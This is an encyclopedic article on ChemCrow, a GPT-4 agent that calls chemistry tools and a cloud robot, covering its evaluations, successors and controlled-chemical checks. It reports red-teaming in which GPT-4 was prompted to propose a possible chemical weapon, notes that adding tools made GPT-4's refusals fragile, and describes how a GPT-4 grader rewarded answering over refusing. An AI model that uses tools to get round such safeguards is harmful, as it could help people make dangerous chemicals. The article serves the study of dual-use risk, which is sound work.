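# ChemCrow, a GPT-4 chemistry agent, and the debate over chemical weapons it raised

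## Chemistry software, language models and dual use before ChemCrow

ChemCrow is a program that lets GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, use chemistry software and a robotic laboratory. A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Rochester in New York State posted the first description, *ChemCrow* by Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), as a preprint on 11 April 2023. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the revised version, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* by Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), on 8 May 2024. The revised version had six authors, up from four, and they included staff of IBM Research, whose robot had made an insect repellent and three catalysts under ChemCrow's direction.

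The program drew attention outside chemistry because it combined advice with the means of acting on it. A system that helps a beginner plan and run a harmless synthesis might also help someone make a poison. Bran and colleagues acknowledged this in the preprint's abstract, citing "a significant risk of misuse".

### Where GPT-4 failed at chemistry

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the model did fairly well on chemistry exams. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it a score of 4 out of 5 on Advanced Placement Chemistry, an American exam for school pupils who take a university-level course, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 2. On a qualifying paper for the US National Chemistry Olympiad, it answered 36 of 60 questions correctly, against 24 for GPT-3.5. Such exams test general knowledge that textbooks repeat many times, but laboratory work requires exact answers about particular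 molecules, and GPT-4 was bad at giving them.

Chemical notation shows the difficulty most clearly. Chemists who work with computers often write a molecule as a line of text in a format called SMILES, which uses letters for atoms and usually leaves out hydrogen. Ethanol, the alcohol in wine, is CCO, for two carbon atoms followed by an oxygen. Swapping the last two letters gives COC, which is dimethyl ether, a propellant gas used in spray cans. The two strings are much alike to a program that predicts plausible text. Names cause similar trouble. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) has rules for turning a structure into a systematic name and back, but a program has to follow them exactly, and a name that merely sounds right may belong to another compound or to none.

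GPT-4 could not reliably convert IUPAC names into structures or multiply 12,345 by 98,765. Bran and colleagues attribute both failures to a design that centres on predicting the next fragment of text. When they gave GPT-4 chemistry tasks without outside help, most of its errors were wrong molecule names, wrong SMILES strings or wrongly predicted reactions. Asked for a way to make the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, it proposed a reaction that needs an aromatic ring, but the intermediate had none. The surrounding prose was fluent, and a reader without chemical training has little chance of spotting such confident inventions, which researchers call hallucinations.

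Chemical registry numbers show why looking things up is better than remembering them. The Chemical Abstracts Service, a division of the American Chemical Society, assigns each substance a CAS number. The painkiller called paracetamol in Europe and acetaminophen in the United States has the number 103-90-2, so suppliers can use either name and still identify the same substance. The final digit is a check on the others. It matches the last digit of the sum obtained by multiplying the other digits, from right to left, by 1, 2, 3 and so on. For paracetamol, the sum is 0×1 + 9×2 + 3×3 + 0×4 + 1×5 = 32, so the check digit is 2. This check catches most typing errors, but confirming that a correctly formed number belongs to paracetamol requires the database.

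### Good software, badly connected

Databases and programs that do these jobs properly had existed for a long time. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) traces the use of computers in chemistry from the quantum-chemical calculations of the 1950s, through the expert systems of the 1980s, which inferred structures from laboratory measurements, to the neural networks of the 2010s. The tasks it describes include predicting a property of a given molecule, such as its solubility or toxicity, and the reverse, proposing new molecules that have a desired property. The reverse task is much harder, since by one estimate cited in the review there may be as many as 10^180 possible stable compounds.

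Another task is synthesis planning, which means working out a sequence of reactions that turns substances one can buy into the molecule one wants. The planner usually works backwards from that molecule. Isoamyl acetate, a banana flavouring, can be made from an alcohol and acetic acid. Both are on sale, so the plan has one step. For a drug such as atorvastatin, the planner has to work back through many steps, and at each one there are several ways to divide the molecule. Computer methods for synthesis planning had also become good before GPT-4. Some of them use techniques from language models and treat a reaction as a translation between the starting materials and the product.

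Chemists lacked a convenient way to use these tools together. OPSIN turns systematic names into structures. PubChem, a public database, holds identifiers and safety data. IBM's RXN for Chemistry predicts reactions and plans syntheses, and AiZynthFinder also plans syntheses. Bran and colleagues observe that such tools mostly sit in separate environments and that many require users to write code, which most experimental chemists have no training in. Somebody who wanted a route to a compound and the price of its ingredients might have to find the structure in one place, convert it to SMILES, paste it into a planner, and then search a supplier's catalogue for each ingredient. None of these steps is difficult for a specialist, but there are many of them, and each program takes input in its own format.

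One answer to this is an agent, a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until the task is done. The outside programs it can call are its tools. Suppose a user asks for the molecular weight of caffeine. The model sends the name to a lookup tool, receives the SMILES string, passes it to a calculator that adds up the atomic weights, and reports 194.2. The model interprets the question and chooses each tool, but it leaves the exact work to software instead of answering from memory.

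Andrew White, a chemical engineer then at Rochester who co-wrote the ChemCrow paper, expected the combination of language models and chemistry tools to spread quickly. "LLMs [large language models] are about to be stapled to every tool in chemistry," White wrote in a commentary that the University of Rochester summarised. Critics had described language models as parrots that repeat their training data. Explaining the name ChemCrow, White told Duoto in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists* (2025) that models with tools were more like crows, which can use tools to solve puzzles. White admitted that the team had fitted this explanation to the name somewhat after the fact.

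The tools a language model uses can include laboratory equipment. A cloud lab is a robotic laboratory that runs experiments sent to it over the internet. Carnegie Mellon University has one, and Chemistry World reports that a team there described Coscientist, a GPT-4 system for designing and running experiments, in the same month as the ChemCrow preprint. ChemCrow used RoboRXN, an IBM Research synthesis robot that also takes instructions over the internet.

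### Dual use and the two lists of controlled chemicals

Chemists have dealt with dual use, the potential for the same knowledge or technology to be used for both good and harm, for more than a century. Much ordinary chemistry is dual use because the reactions and equipment that produce medicines, dyes and pesticides can also produce poisons. International rules therefore try to distinguish permitted from forbidden activities mainly by their purpose.

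The main treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so, and requires them to destroy any they have. Its definition of a chemical weapon is deliberately broad. It covers any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient used to make one) unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A chemical can therefore count as a weapon even if it is not on any list.

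The convention's three schedules have a narrower job. They tell governments what to declare and tell inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's agency in The Hague, where to look. The sorting follows the danger of a substance and how much legitimate use it has:

- Schedule 1 holds chemical weapons themselves and close relatives with little or no peaceful use. Members may make only small amounts, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
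- Schedule 2 holds substances that pose a significant risk but that industry makes in modest quantities for legitimate products.
- Schedule 3 holds substances that industry makes on a large scale and that could nevertheless contribute to a weapon.

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement among some forty governments to coordinate export controls. It began meeting in 1985, after Iraq had acquired materials for chemical weapons through ordinary commerce. Its participants agree on common lists of goods that require an export licence, including a list of chemical weapons precursors. This list overlaps with the convention's schedules but also includes other substances. Listed chemicals can still be exported under licence, for example to a paint factory, but an official can refuse the licence if the buyer's account is not credible. "Controlled chemical" here means a substance on the convention's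 schedules or the Australia Group's precursor list, the two sources against which ChemCrow checks a molecule.

Both systems depend on people who know what a substance is and can ask why someone wants it. They were not designed to account for software that proposes substances nobody has described before.

### A drug-discovery model in reverse

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, 2022), a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, made that possibility public in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses machine learning to look for drugs. Filippa Lentzos studies biological and chemical threats at King's College London. The work began when the company was invited to speak about the misuse of machine learning for drug discovery at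 Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference that meets every two years to review scientific trends that might threaten security, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

The company already had a program that generated candidate molecules and scored them, normally steering away from toxicity. For the talk, the researchers made it seek toxicity instead, which turned a thought experiment into what King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls a "computational proof". Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reports that the run took under six hours, and Suuberg's *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (2022) counts 40,000 candidates. The most widely repeated comparison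 was with the nerve agent VX. Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, described designs that were as toxic as VX or more so. The researchers later briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The result was narrower than the headlines suggested. Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones was only predicted, and such predictions become less reliable the more a molecule differs from those the model was trained on. The researchers did not work out how to make the molecules or whether anyone could. A weapon must also be stable enough to store and handle, which a toxicity score does not measure. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the worry as an "unreasonable spectre" and pointed out that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. That objection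 has some force, since a person who wants a chemical weapon does not need a new one. It is weaker against the concern that controlling chemicals by list works poorly if software can produce thousands of unlisted candidates. The commentary did establish that the change of direction was easy for people who already had the program, the data and the training to use them.

Only specialists could run the generator, which was not a language model, whereas anyone with an account could ask GPT-4 questions in plain English and get answers.

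### Andrew White and the testing of GPT-4

From August 2022, OpenAI recruited outside experts to search the unfinished GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour, a practice called red teaming. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model, reports more than 50 such experts and lists chemistry among their fields. White was one of them. The University of Rochester dates White's access to early versions of GPT-4 from September 2022, but in the interview with Duoto, White remembered starting around October.

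The fullest public account of White's part is Murgia's (2023) *OpenAI's red team*, in the *Financial Times*. Murgia reported that White had prompted GPT-4 to propose a compound that could potentially be used as a chemical weapon. White had also connected the model to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. He thought the technology would help everyone do chemistry faster and more accurately, but added that "there is also significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry."

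Murgia goes further in the opening sentence and refers to "an entirely new nerve agent". This seems to conflict with the System Card, in which OpenAI states that the testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, although it readily reworked some that were already public. The two statements may be compatible, because suggesting a structure is much less than engineering a substance, and neither source reports that anyone made or tested the compound. The safest reading is that GPT-4 produced a proposal that alarmed a competent chemist. Nobody outside the exercise can say how good the proposal was. Murgia also wrote that the findings allowed OpenAI to ensure that such results would not appear in the public version. OpenAI was more cautious about its safeguards, which it called "limited" and in some cases "brittle".

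The testers' findings on weapons in general were mixed. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours without loss of accuracy. This comparison was a first attempt to measure added risk, the harm a system makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. The benefit was likely to be greatest for people without scientific training. But GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and longer answers contained more mistakes. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to acquire such weapons, because doing so also requires materials and equipment that are often hard to get. It also noted that the testers had not set out to estimate how likely anyone was to try.

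Other specialists were calmer than White. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent about ten hours testing the model on security questions, told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do ...*, "I didn't think it was that scary." John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who studies how to evaluate AI systems, doubted that research was the main obstacle for someone seeking such a weapon. But Kahn was speaking of GPT-4 by itself and thought the question would need revisiting if the model were "hooked up to other systems". Several of the testers who spoke to Murgia also worried about connecting language models to outside sources.

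The System Card describes one such connection, in which a tester gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools and used the combination to find purchasable alternatives to a given compound. The demonstration started from a leukaemia drug, but OpenAI warned that the same approach could apply to dangerous substances. The description resembles what White told the *Financial Times*, and ChemCrow also uses a language model that calls chemistry software in a loop. But the passage does not name the tester or mention ChemCrow, which had not yet appeared.

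White's own account supports a looser link. White told Duoto that, around the time of the GPT-4 tests, models became much more accurate with external tools, and that "the work that led to ChemCrow" had shown this for calculators and chemistry software. The preprint appeared four weeks after GPT-4 was released, and Murgia's article came out three days after the preprint, so the public learned of the tests and the program at almost the same time. Later accounts tend to merge the two. Rose-Hulman, the Indiana college where White studied, attributes White's meetings with the White House and the National Security Council to the testing. Latent Space's *Automating Science*, the notes to a podcast interview with White, credits ChemCrow with a White House briefing and says that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, presented the paper to the president.

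## How ChemCrow plans and runs a synthesis, and how well it did

ChemCrow consists of written instructions for GPT-4, a set of tools, and an ordinary program that runs a tool whenever GPT-4 calls one. It gives GPT-4 no extra training in chemistry.

### A request for an insect repellent

The instructions list each tool's name, purpose and required input. They also require GPT-4 to write in a fixed format, which Bran and colleagues took from an earlier method called ReAct. The model first writes a "Thought", which describes its progress and the next step. It then writes an "Action", which names a tool, and an "Action Input", which is the text to send to that tool. The model stops writing while the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text as an "Observation". The model then writes a new Thought, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer.

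The main example in the journal version starts from the request "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent". In outline, the run goes like this:

1. The request names no compound, so GPT-4 calls a search tool to find one. The search turns up DEET, the active ingredient of many repellents.
2. The planning software needs a structure and not a name. GPT-4 sends "DEET" to a conversion tool, which returns the SMILES string CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1.
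3. GPT-4 passes this string to the tool that controls the robot. Safety checks start automatically, and if they find no problem, the tool asks IBM's RXN for Chemistry for a route and a procedure.
4. Once the procedure is ready and the user has agreed, the tool launches the run on RoboRXN and returns a message confirming the launch. GPT-4 then writes its final answer.

GPT-4 works out very little of the chemistry in such a run. It mainly chooses the compound and the order in which to use the tools. A script could do the same for one fixed task, but a programmer would have to write a new one for each kind of request.

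### The tools

The preprint described 13 tools. Bran and colleagues give the number in the journal version as 18, although their methods section describes 19, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Tools | Use |
|---|---|---|
| General | Web search, literature search, Python, questions to the user | Finding information, calculating, training small prediction models, asking for help or permission |
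| Molecules | Name to SMILES, name to CAS number, price, weight, similarity, functional groups, patent check, modification | Identifying a molecule, describing it, finding out whether it is on sale or under patent, proposing close relatives |
| Reactions | Reaction naming, product prediction, synthesis planning, execution | Classifying a reaction, predicting its product, working out a route, running it on the robot |
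| Safety | Controlled-chemical check, explosives check, safety summary | Stopping some requests and describing hazards |

These tools are not equally reliable. The molecular weight tool will be right if the structure is right. The reaction predictor and the synthesis planner are neural networks trained on past reactions, so they can be wrong about a new one. The literature search depends on a language model to summarise the passages closest to the question and to write an answer from the summaries. GPT-4 receives every result as a line of text after the word "Observation".

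### From a plan to a running robot

A synthesis route specifies which substances to combine, but a robot also needs quantities, temperatures, times and an order of operations. IBM's software predicts these as a list of machine actions such as adding, stirring and extracting. RoboRXN checks the list before running it. Predicted lists often fail this check, with errors such as "not enough solvent" or "invalid purify action", and a chemist would normally correct them by hand. ChemCrow's execution tool instead passes the errors to a language model, which revises the procedure (by increasing the amount of solvent, for instance) and resubmits it until the platform accepts it. The tool then asks the user for permission to start.

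The platform's check establishes only that the robot can carry out the steps. Chemical analysis is needed afterwards to determine whether the reaction gave the intended product. For DEET, the robot combined two ingredients in a solvent and stirred them at 25 °C for an hour. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, then gave a reading of 192.14 against an expected 192.

ChemCrow made three more compounds in this way after a request for a catalyst to speed up the Diels–Alder reaction, a standard method of building rings of six atoms. They were the Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto thiourea catalysts, and their masses also matched. All four products were already known, and each synthesis joined two ingredients in a single step. The supplement to the journal paper gives no yields for them, so although the procedures worked, it is hard to judge how well.

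The one new molecule came from a different kind of task, with more human help. Bran and colleagues gave ChemCrow 20,247 records of how light-absorbing molecules behave in various solvents. They told it to clean the data, train a model to predict the wavelength each molecule absorbs most strongly, and choose a candidate that should absorb at 369 nanometres. The 35 candidates were all absent from patents and PubChem, and all could be made from ingredients the laboratory had in stock. People then made the chosen molecule in two steps, in ordinary flasks rather than on the robot. It absorbed at 336 nanometres, 33 below the target, which is about what one would expect from a model whose typical error was 37. The molecule was a real discovery in the sense that nobody had reported it before, but the model's predictions were too coarse for choosing a molecule with a precise colour.

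The claim that ChemCrow worked "autonomously" applies to only part of the work. The program chose a compound, obtained a plan, repaired the procedure and started the robot, but people had built and selected the tools, equipped the laboratory, written the request and given permission. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, describes the demonstration as selected syntheses "under an expert-designed workflow". Bran and colleagues concede that anyone with access to the tools could have used them one at a time "with likely the same result". They add in the supplement that it would be unreasonable to expect ChemCrow to outperform the synthesis planners it relies on. ChemCrow saves users the work of moving between programs, which matters most to people who would not have known which ones to use.

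### Two evaluations of the 2023 system

Bran and colleagues compared ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 twice. Both comparisons used a model from early 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

In the preprint, Bran and colleagues marked the answers themselves on a scale from 1 to 10. ChemCrow averaged 9.25 for chemical accuracy and 9.62 for completing the task, while GPT-4 averaged 4.79 and 6.87. One of ChemCrow's high-scoring answers was a plan for making atorvastatin. It started with a compound one step away from the finished drug, sold at 9 dollars for 250 milligrams, and removed a single protecting group. With the solvent and the reagent, the materials cost 91 dollars. The plan was sensible, and better than GPT-4's route, which did not lead to atorvastatin at all, but the supplier had already done nearly all of the synthesis.

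The journal version used a more careful procedure. Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow's and GPT-4's answers to 14 tasks covering synthesis, molecular design and the explanation of reactions. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers and had ChemCrow's rewritten as a plain summary, because its Thoughts and Actions would have revealed which answer was its own. They also turned the names and SMILES strings into drawings. GPT-4's answers sometimes needed a good deal of interpretation for this, because the names it gave did not always match the reactions it described.

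The experts preferred ChemCrow to plain GPT-4 overall, most strongly on the harder tasks. They rated the two about equally for quality of reasoning, as one would expect, since GPT-4 does the reasoning in both. Plain GPT-4 did better on easy questions about famous molecules, such as how to make paracetamol, aspirin or DEET, because it could give a fuller answer from memory. ChemCrow was somewhat disadvantaged on these questions because it had been instructed to prefer tools to its own knowledge. Still, it is a little awkward that plain GPT-4 could give the better answer for DEET, which was chosen to demonstrate the robot.

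GPT-4 also graded the answers, in the role of a teacher marking two students, and its marks disagreed with the chemists'. It rated ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 about equal in the preprint and preferred plain GPT-4 in the journal version. The disagreement is clearest for Takemoto's catalyst. ChemCrow proposed a one-step synthesis, which the robot had carried out. Plain GPT-4 proposed six steps that included needless protecting groups and did not lead to the product. The grader still gave plain GPT-4 the higher mark and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis".

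This happened for two reasons. The researchers had asked the grader to judge whether an answer addressed the task and whether its reasoning was sound, and a long, fluent answer looks good on both counts. The grader also had no more chemical knowledge than the model it was marking, so it was unlikely to detect flaws that GPT-4 had missed when writing a route. Bran and colleagues concluded that such grading was unusable where factual accuracy matters.

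The researchers also tested whether ChemCrow gave consistent answers. In five separate runs, they asked it to predict what one starting material would turn into with each of two catalysts, and then to explain the difference. The tools returned the correct products every time. But in two of the runs, GPT-4 misread one of the SMILES strings and described a double bond that the molecule did not have, so its explanation was wrong. This happened even though the researchers had set the model to vary its wording very little.

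Four graders and 14 tasks are too few to support precise claims, and Bran and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of tasks may have been biased. The comparison shows that tools made GPT-4 more accurate on specialised questions about synthesis in 2023, but it cannot show that they help with chemistry in general.

### When tools help and when they get in the way

Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *ChemToolAgent*, tested that wider claim. They ran ChemCrow with newer models on over a thousand questions and compared it with the same models working alone, and with an agent of their own that had 29 tools. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the percentages of correct answers included these:

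| Task | GPT-4o alone | ChemCrow | ChemToolAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Work back from a product to its ingredients | 0.0 | 8.0 | 42.0 |
| Turn a SMILES string into a systematic name | 0.0 | 2.0 | 70.0 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44.0 | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5 | 43.3 | 71.0 |
| College calculation problems | 60.7 | 52.5 | 60.1 |
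| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 27.5 | 33.8 |

ChemCrow's good reaction predictor helped it score six times as high as GPT-4o alone at predicting reactions. It had no tool for predicting side effects, and it did worse than GPT-4o alone on that task. On exam questions, both agents did worse than GPT-4o.

Yu and colleagues reviewed ChemToolAgent's mistakes with a chemist. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of the errors came from the tools, mostly from wrong predictions by neural networks. On the exam questions, more than 90% were reasoning errors, usually a small slip partway through an otherwise correct method. The researchers suspect that choosing tools and interpreting their output distracts the model from the problem, but they did not test this explanation directly.

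The size of the loss depends on the model and the questions. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o, the drop on the school and college questions was much smaller, from 76.7% for Claude alone to 68.6% for ChemCrow. On all four sets of multiple-choice questions in *ChemPro* (2026), which draws on Indian school textbooks and entrance exams, ChemCrow and GPT-4o tied or came within three points of each other, so the tools added little where the model already knew the material.

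Tools still helped AI models in 2026 with work that requires software. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 1,078 tasks covering molecule design, synthesis planning, laboratory procedures and the interpretation of measurements. Every model did far better with tools than without. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 with tools and 0.239 without, and stronger models generally gained more. The test did not include the leading closed models, so it does not show the limit of what AI could do by late 2026.

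Synthesis planning was among the weakest areas. The highest score for finding a complete route was 0.31, but this understates the models' ability, because an answer counted only if it matched the route in a patent, and a different route that would have worked scored zero. The two DeepSeek models lost more marks to such mismatches than to unusable routes. Other failures were clearer mistakes. GLM-5.3 considered whether an additive might disable the catalyst in one reaction, dismissed the idea as speculative and predicted a yield of 80%, but the measured yield was 0.5%. Another model ranked a structure first after a tool had reported that its formula was wrong.

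Agents can also trust their tools too much. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted some of the values that chemistry agents looked up. The agents used the wrong value in 681 of 702 cases and repeated the faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. When the first lookup was wrong, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%. A person who knows roughly what a boiling point or molecular weight should be might have checked the value again.

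### ChemCrow and its successors in 2026

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, criticise ChemCrow for its complicated installation, fragile links to outside software and unreliable tool calls. This is a judgement in a review, not a test result, and their list of ChemCrow's tools includes some that the original paper does not mention. But the criticism is plausible, since a program that depends on a dozen outside services can break whenever one of them changes.

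Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAi Copilot*, tested ChemCrow on 45 drug design tasks, using a 2026 DeepSeek model in place of GPT-4. It averaged 49.2%, while Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, reached 69.7% with the same model. ChemCrow interpreted the requests as well as any of its rivals, but only about 26% of its tool calls produced valid output. The researchers designed the tasks to compare these systems with their own, which scored highest, and drug design was not ChemCrow's strongest area. Even so, Codex beat ChemCrow without any special knowledge of chemistry, apparently because it was better at writing and running code.

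The most striking progress has been in planning. Philippe Schwaller's group at EPFL, which helped create ChemCrow, published a system called SynthEx in August 2026. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,098 complex natural molecules. AiZynthFinder, a conventional planner that picks from a library of known reaction types, found complete routes for 13.8% of them when given up to half an hour for each. SynthEx found routes for 63.9%.

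In ChemCrow, GPT-4 left route planning to specialised software, whereas SynthEx uses language models to propose the strategy, write out the reactions and criticise the result. A conventional planner fills in only the simple steps that remain. The language models alone completed 25% of the routes, and the combination did much better than either part.

Ten synthetic chemists rated key steps from SynthEx and from published syntheses without knowing which was which. They rated SynthEx's steps about as feasible and elegant as the published ones, but slightly lower in strategic value. The comparison covered only molecules for which SynthEx had proposed a strategy similar to the published one. Nobody has yet tried its routes in a laboratory. For one molecule, a group that had tried a related approach and failed thought SynthEx's version was more likely to work. The group plans to test it.

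Agents have also begun to learn from their own experiments, which ChemCrow did not do in its four syntheses. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026), from the University of Tokyo, describes a system that ran 18 experiments growing thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. After each result, the system revised a written account of how temperature affects the crystals. It chose experiments based on earlier results and deliberately tested conditions it predicted would fail. It found that good crystals form only between 650 and 690 °C. The system worked with a single material, so it had far less to decide than a chemist planning a new drug.

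## The checks for controlled chemicals and the authors' changing account of misuse

In April 2023, ChemCrow could plan a synthesis but had no tool for running one. It had no check for controlled chemicals, and the only safety tool among its 13 tools looked up hazard information. By October 2023, Bran and colleagues had posted a revision with 18 tools, including the connection to IBM's robot and a check against the chemical weapons lists. They had also removed most of what they had written about deliberate misuse.

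### Three versions of the paper

The April preprint's section on dual use explained the misuse warning in the abstract. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to decline some dangerous requests. Bran and colleagues argued that such safeguards "become fragile" in a system like ChemCrow, because adding tools and simple instructions could undo them. They gave a request related to a nerve agent as an example, and concluded that it was "essential to implement additional measures" against such threats.

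A milder example among the preprint's test questions asked what safety concerns arise in making tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. Plain GPT-4 said that making THC is illegal in many countries, declined to discuss the synthesis and gave general laboratory advice. ChemCrow looked up a reaction and listed the hazards of the substances involved. GPT-4 then graded ChemCrow's answer 9 out of 10 and the refusal 5, because the refusal had not addressed the whole task.

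Bran and colleagues presented this as a case of tools enabling unintended use. It is weak evidence for that, since the question was about safety and GPT-4 without tools may have been overcautious. The grades are more worrying than the answers, because a developer who tuned an agent to score well under this kind of grading would be teaching it never to refuse.

The later versions treated misuse quite differently:

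| | April 2023 preprint | October 2023 revision | May 2024 journal article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Connection to a robot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check for controlled chemicals | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse warning in the abstract | Yes | No | No |
| Section on dual use | Yes | No | No |
| Further safety measures | "Essential" | Expert review "could" help | Extensive ones "not currently essential" |

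The October revision dropped the preprint's section on dual use but kept its discussion of unintended risks, such as accidents among untrained users, faulty reasoning and disputes over intellectual property. In April, the conclusion listed planning the synthesis of "potentially hazardous substances" among ChemCrow's abilities, but the journal article refers instead to substances of widely varying complexity. Bran and colleagues still cite the 2022 commentary on the drug-discovery model that generated toxic molecules and a paper White co-wrote on censoring chemical data to reduce dual-use risk, but now only to support a general sentence about responsible development.

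Neither later version gives a reason for the cut. The paper was under review in October, so a reviewer or editor may have asked for it, or the researchers may have thought the new checks dealt with the problem. Removing an example of misuse can also be a precaution. Still, the timing is awkward, because the discussion of deliberate misuse was cut from the same version that gave ChemCrow a robot.

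### The claim that ChemCrow adds little risk

In the journal article, but not in the October revision, Bran and colleagues write that ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of "using the individual open-source tools", and that extensive mitigation is therefore "not currently essential". They would reconsider if new tools brought notable new risks.

This statement and the April warning can both be true because they compare ChemCrow with different things. In April, the researchers compared it with plain GPT-4, which would refuse some requests that ChemCrow might carry out. In 2024, they compared it with the separate chemistry programs, which had no language model to refuse requests. ChemCrow could be riskier than GPT-4 alone and still add little for someone who already knows how to use the programs.

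The 2024 claim is therefore most convincing for trained chemists. For beginners, it conflicts with the article's abstract, where the researchers say ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts. If ChemCrow helps a beginner make something useful, it could presumably also help them make something harmful, unless something else prevents it, such as a lack of materials or laboratory skill. The researchers did not test this. They compared ChemCrow with GPT-4 but did not compare people using ChemCrow with people using the same tools one by one.

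The phrase "individual open-source tools" is also too broad, because the program that classifies reactions and RoboRXN are both proprietary. A member of the public could not simply have used the robot without ChemCrow, so the comparison works better for ChemCrow's advice than for its ability to run experiments.

The promise to reconsider if new tools raise the risk is sensible but vague. Bran and colleagues describe the set of tools as very easy to expand, and anyone who adapts the program can add to it. They do not say how to decide when an addition has made ChemCrow more dangerous, or who should decide.

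### How the safety tools work

The journal version has three safety tools. The most important, ControlledChemicalCheck, takes a molecule's CAS number or SMILES string and looks for it in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules and the Australia Group's list of precursors. It runs automatically whenever a user asks how to make a molecule or asks ChemCrow to make it. If the molecule is on a list, ChemCrow stops at once.

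The user then sees a warning that it is illegal and unethical to propose compounds with properties similar to those of a controlled chemical. The legal claim is too broad, since the convention does not ban a compound merely for resembling a listed one. A blunt warning may still be reasonable, because the program cannot check a user's licence.

ExplosiveCheck also runs automatically when someone asks for a synthesis. It looks up the molecule in PubChem and reads its classification under the Globally Harmonized System, the international scheme behind the hazard symbols on chemical labels. If the classification is "Explosive", the user gets a warning or an error.

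SafetySummary provides information but does not block anything. It collects PubChem's data on a substance, and a language model summarizes them under four headings: dangers to the person handling it, hazard classification, environmental effects, and whether it is a known controlled chemical. Where PubChem has no data, GPT-4 may fill the gap but must state that it has done so. The user may therefore be relying on GPT-4 for the least-studied substances, on which it is probably least reliable.

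ChemCrow can also summarize real data badly. In April, its answer about THC listed "HIV transmission risk" among the compound's hazards. THC does not transmit HIV, and the phrase was probably garbled advice to patients.

Some of these protections are ordinary code, which runs regardless of what GPT-4 decides. Others are written instructions that GPT-4 has to follow, such as checking safety information before continuing a task. According to the supplement by Bran and colleagues, ChemCrow runs the safety workflow for every prompt it receives. In the article's example of an ordinary request, for paracetamol, the check finds no match, so ChemCrow continues and adds general laboratory safety advice to the procedure.

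Access to such information does not necessarily improve a model's judgement about safety. *LabSafety Bench* (2024), which tests how well language models understand laboratory hazards, evaluated ChemCrow with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and found that it did not significantly improve the results. ChemCrow slightly lowered accuracy on text-only multiple-choice questions and slightly improved answers about realistic scenarios, especially when the model had to identify the consequences of an action. The test does not cover weapons, but it does cover accidents, the main risk that SafetySummary is meant to reduce.

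### Measuring similarity

If a molecule is on neither list, ControlledChemicalCheck compares it with the listed molecules and issues a warning if the highest similarity score is above 0.35.

To calculate the score, the program first turns each molecule into a fingerprint, a record of the small structural features it contains. ChemCrow uses a type called ECFP2, in which each feature describes an atom and its immediate surroundings. The program then calculates the Tanimoto similarity of the two fingerprints:

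T = c / (a + b − c)

Here a is the number of features in the first molecule, b is the number in the second, and c is the number they share. The denominator is the number of features found in either molecule, with shared ones counted once. The result is 0 if the fingerprints have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.

Suppose one molecule has 20 features, the other has 25, and they share 12. The similarity is 12 / (20 + 25 − 12) = 12/33, or about 0.36, so the user gets a warning, even though 8 features of the first molecule and 13 of the second are not shared. The threshold therefore covers fairly different molecules as well as nearly identical ones.

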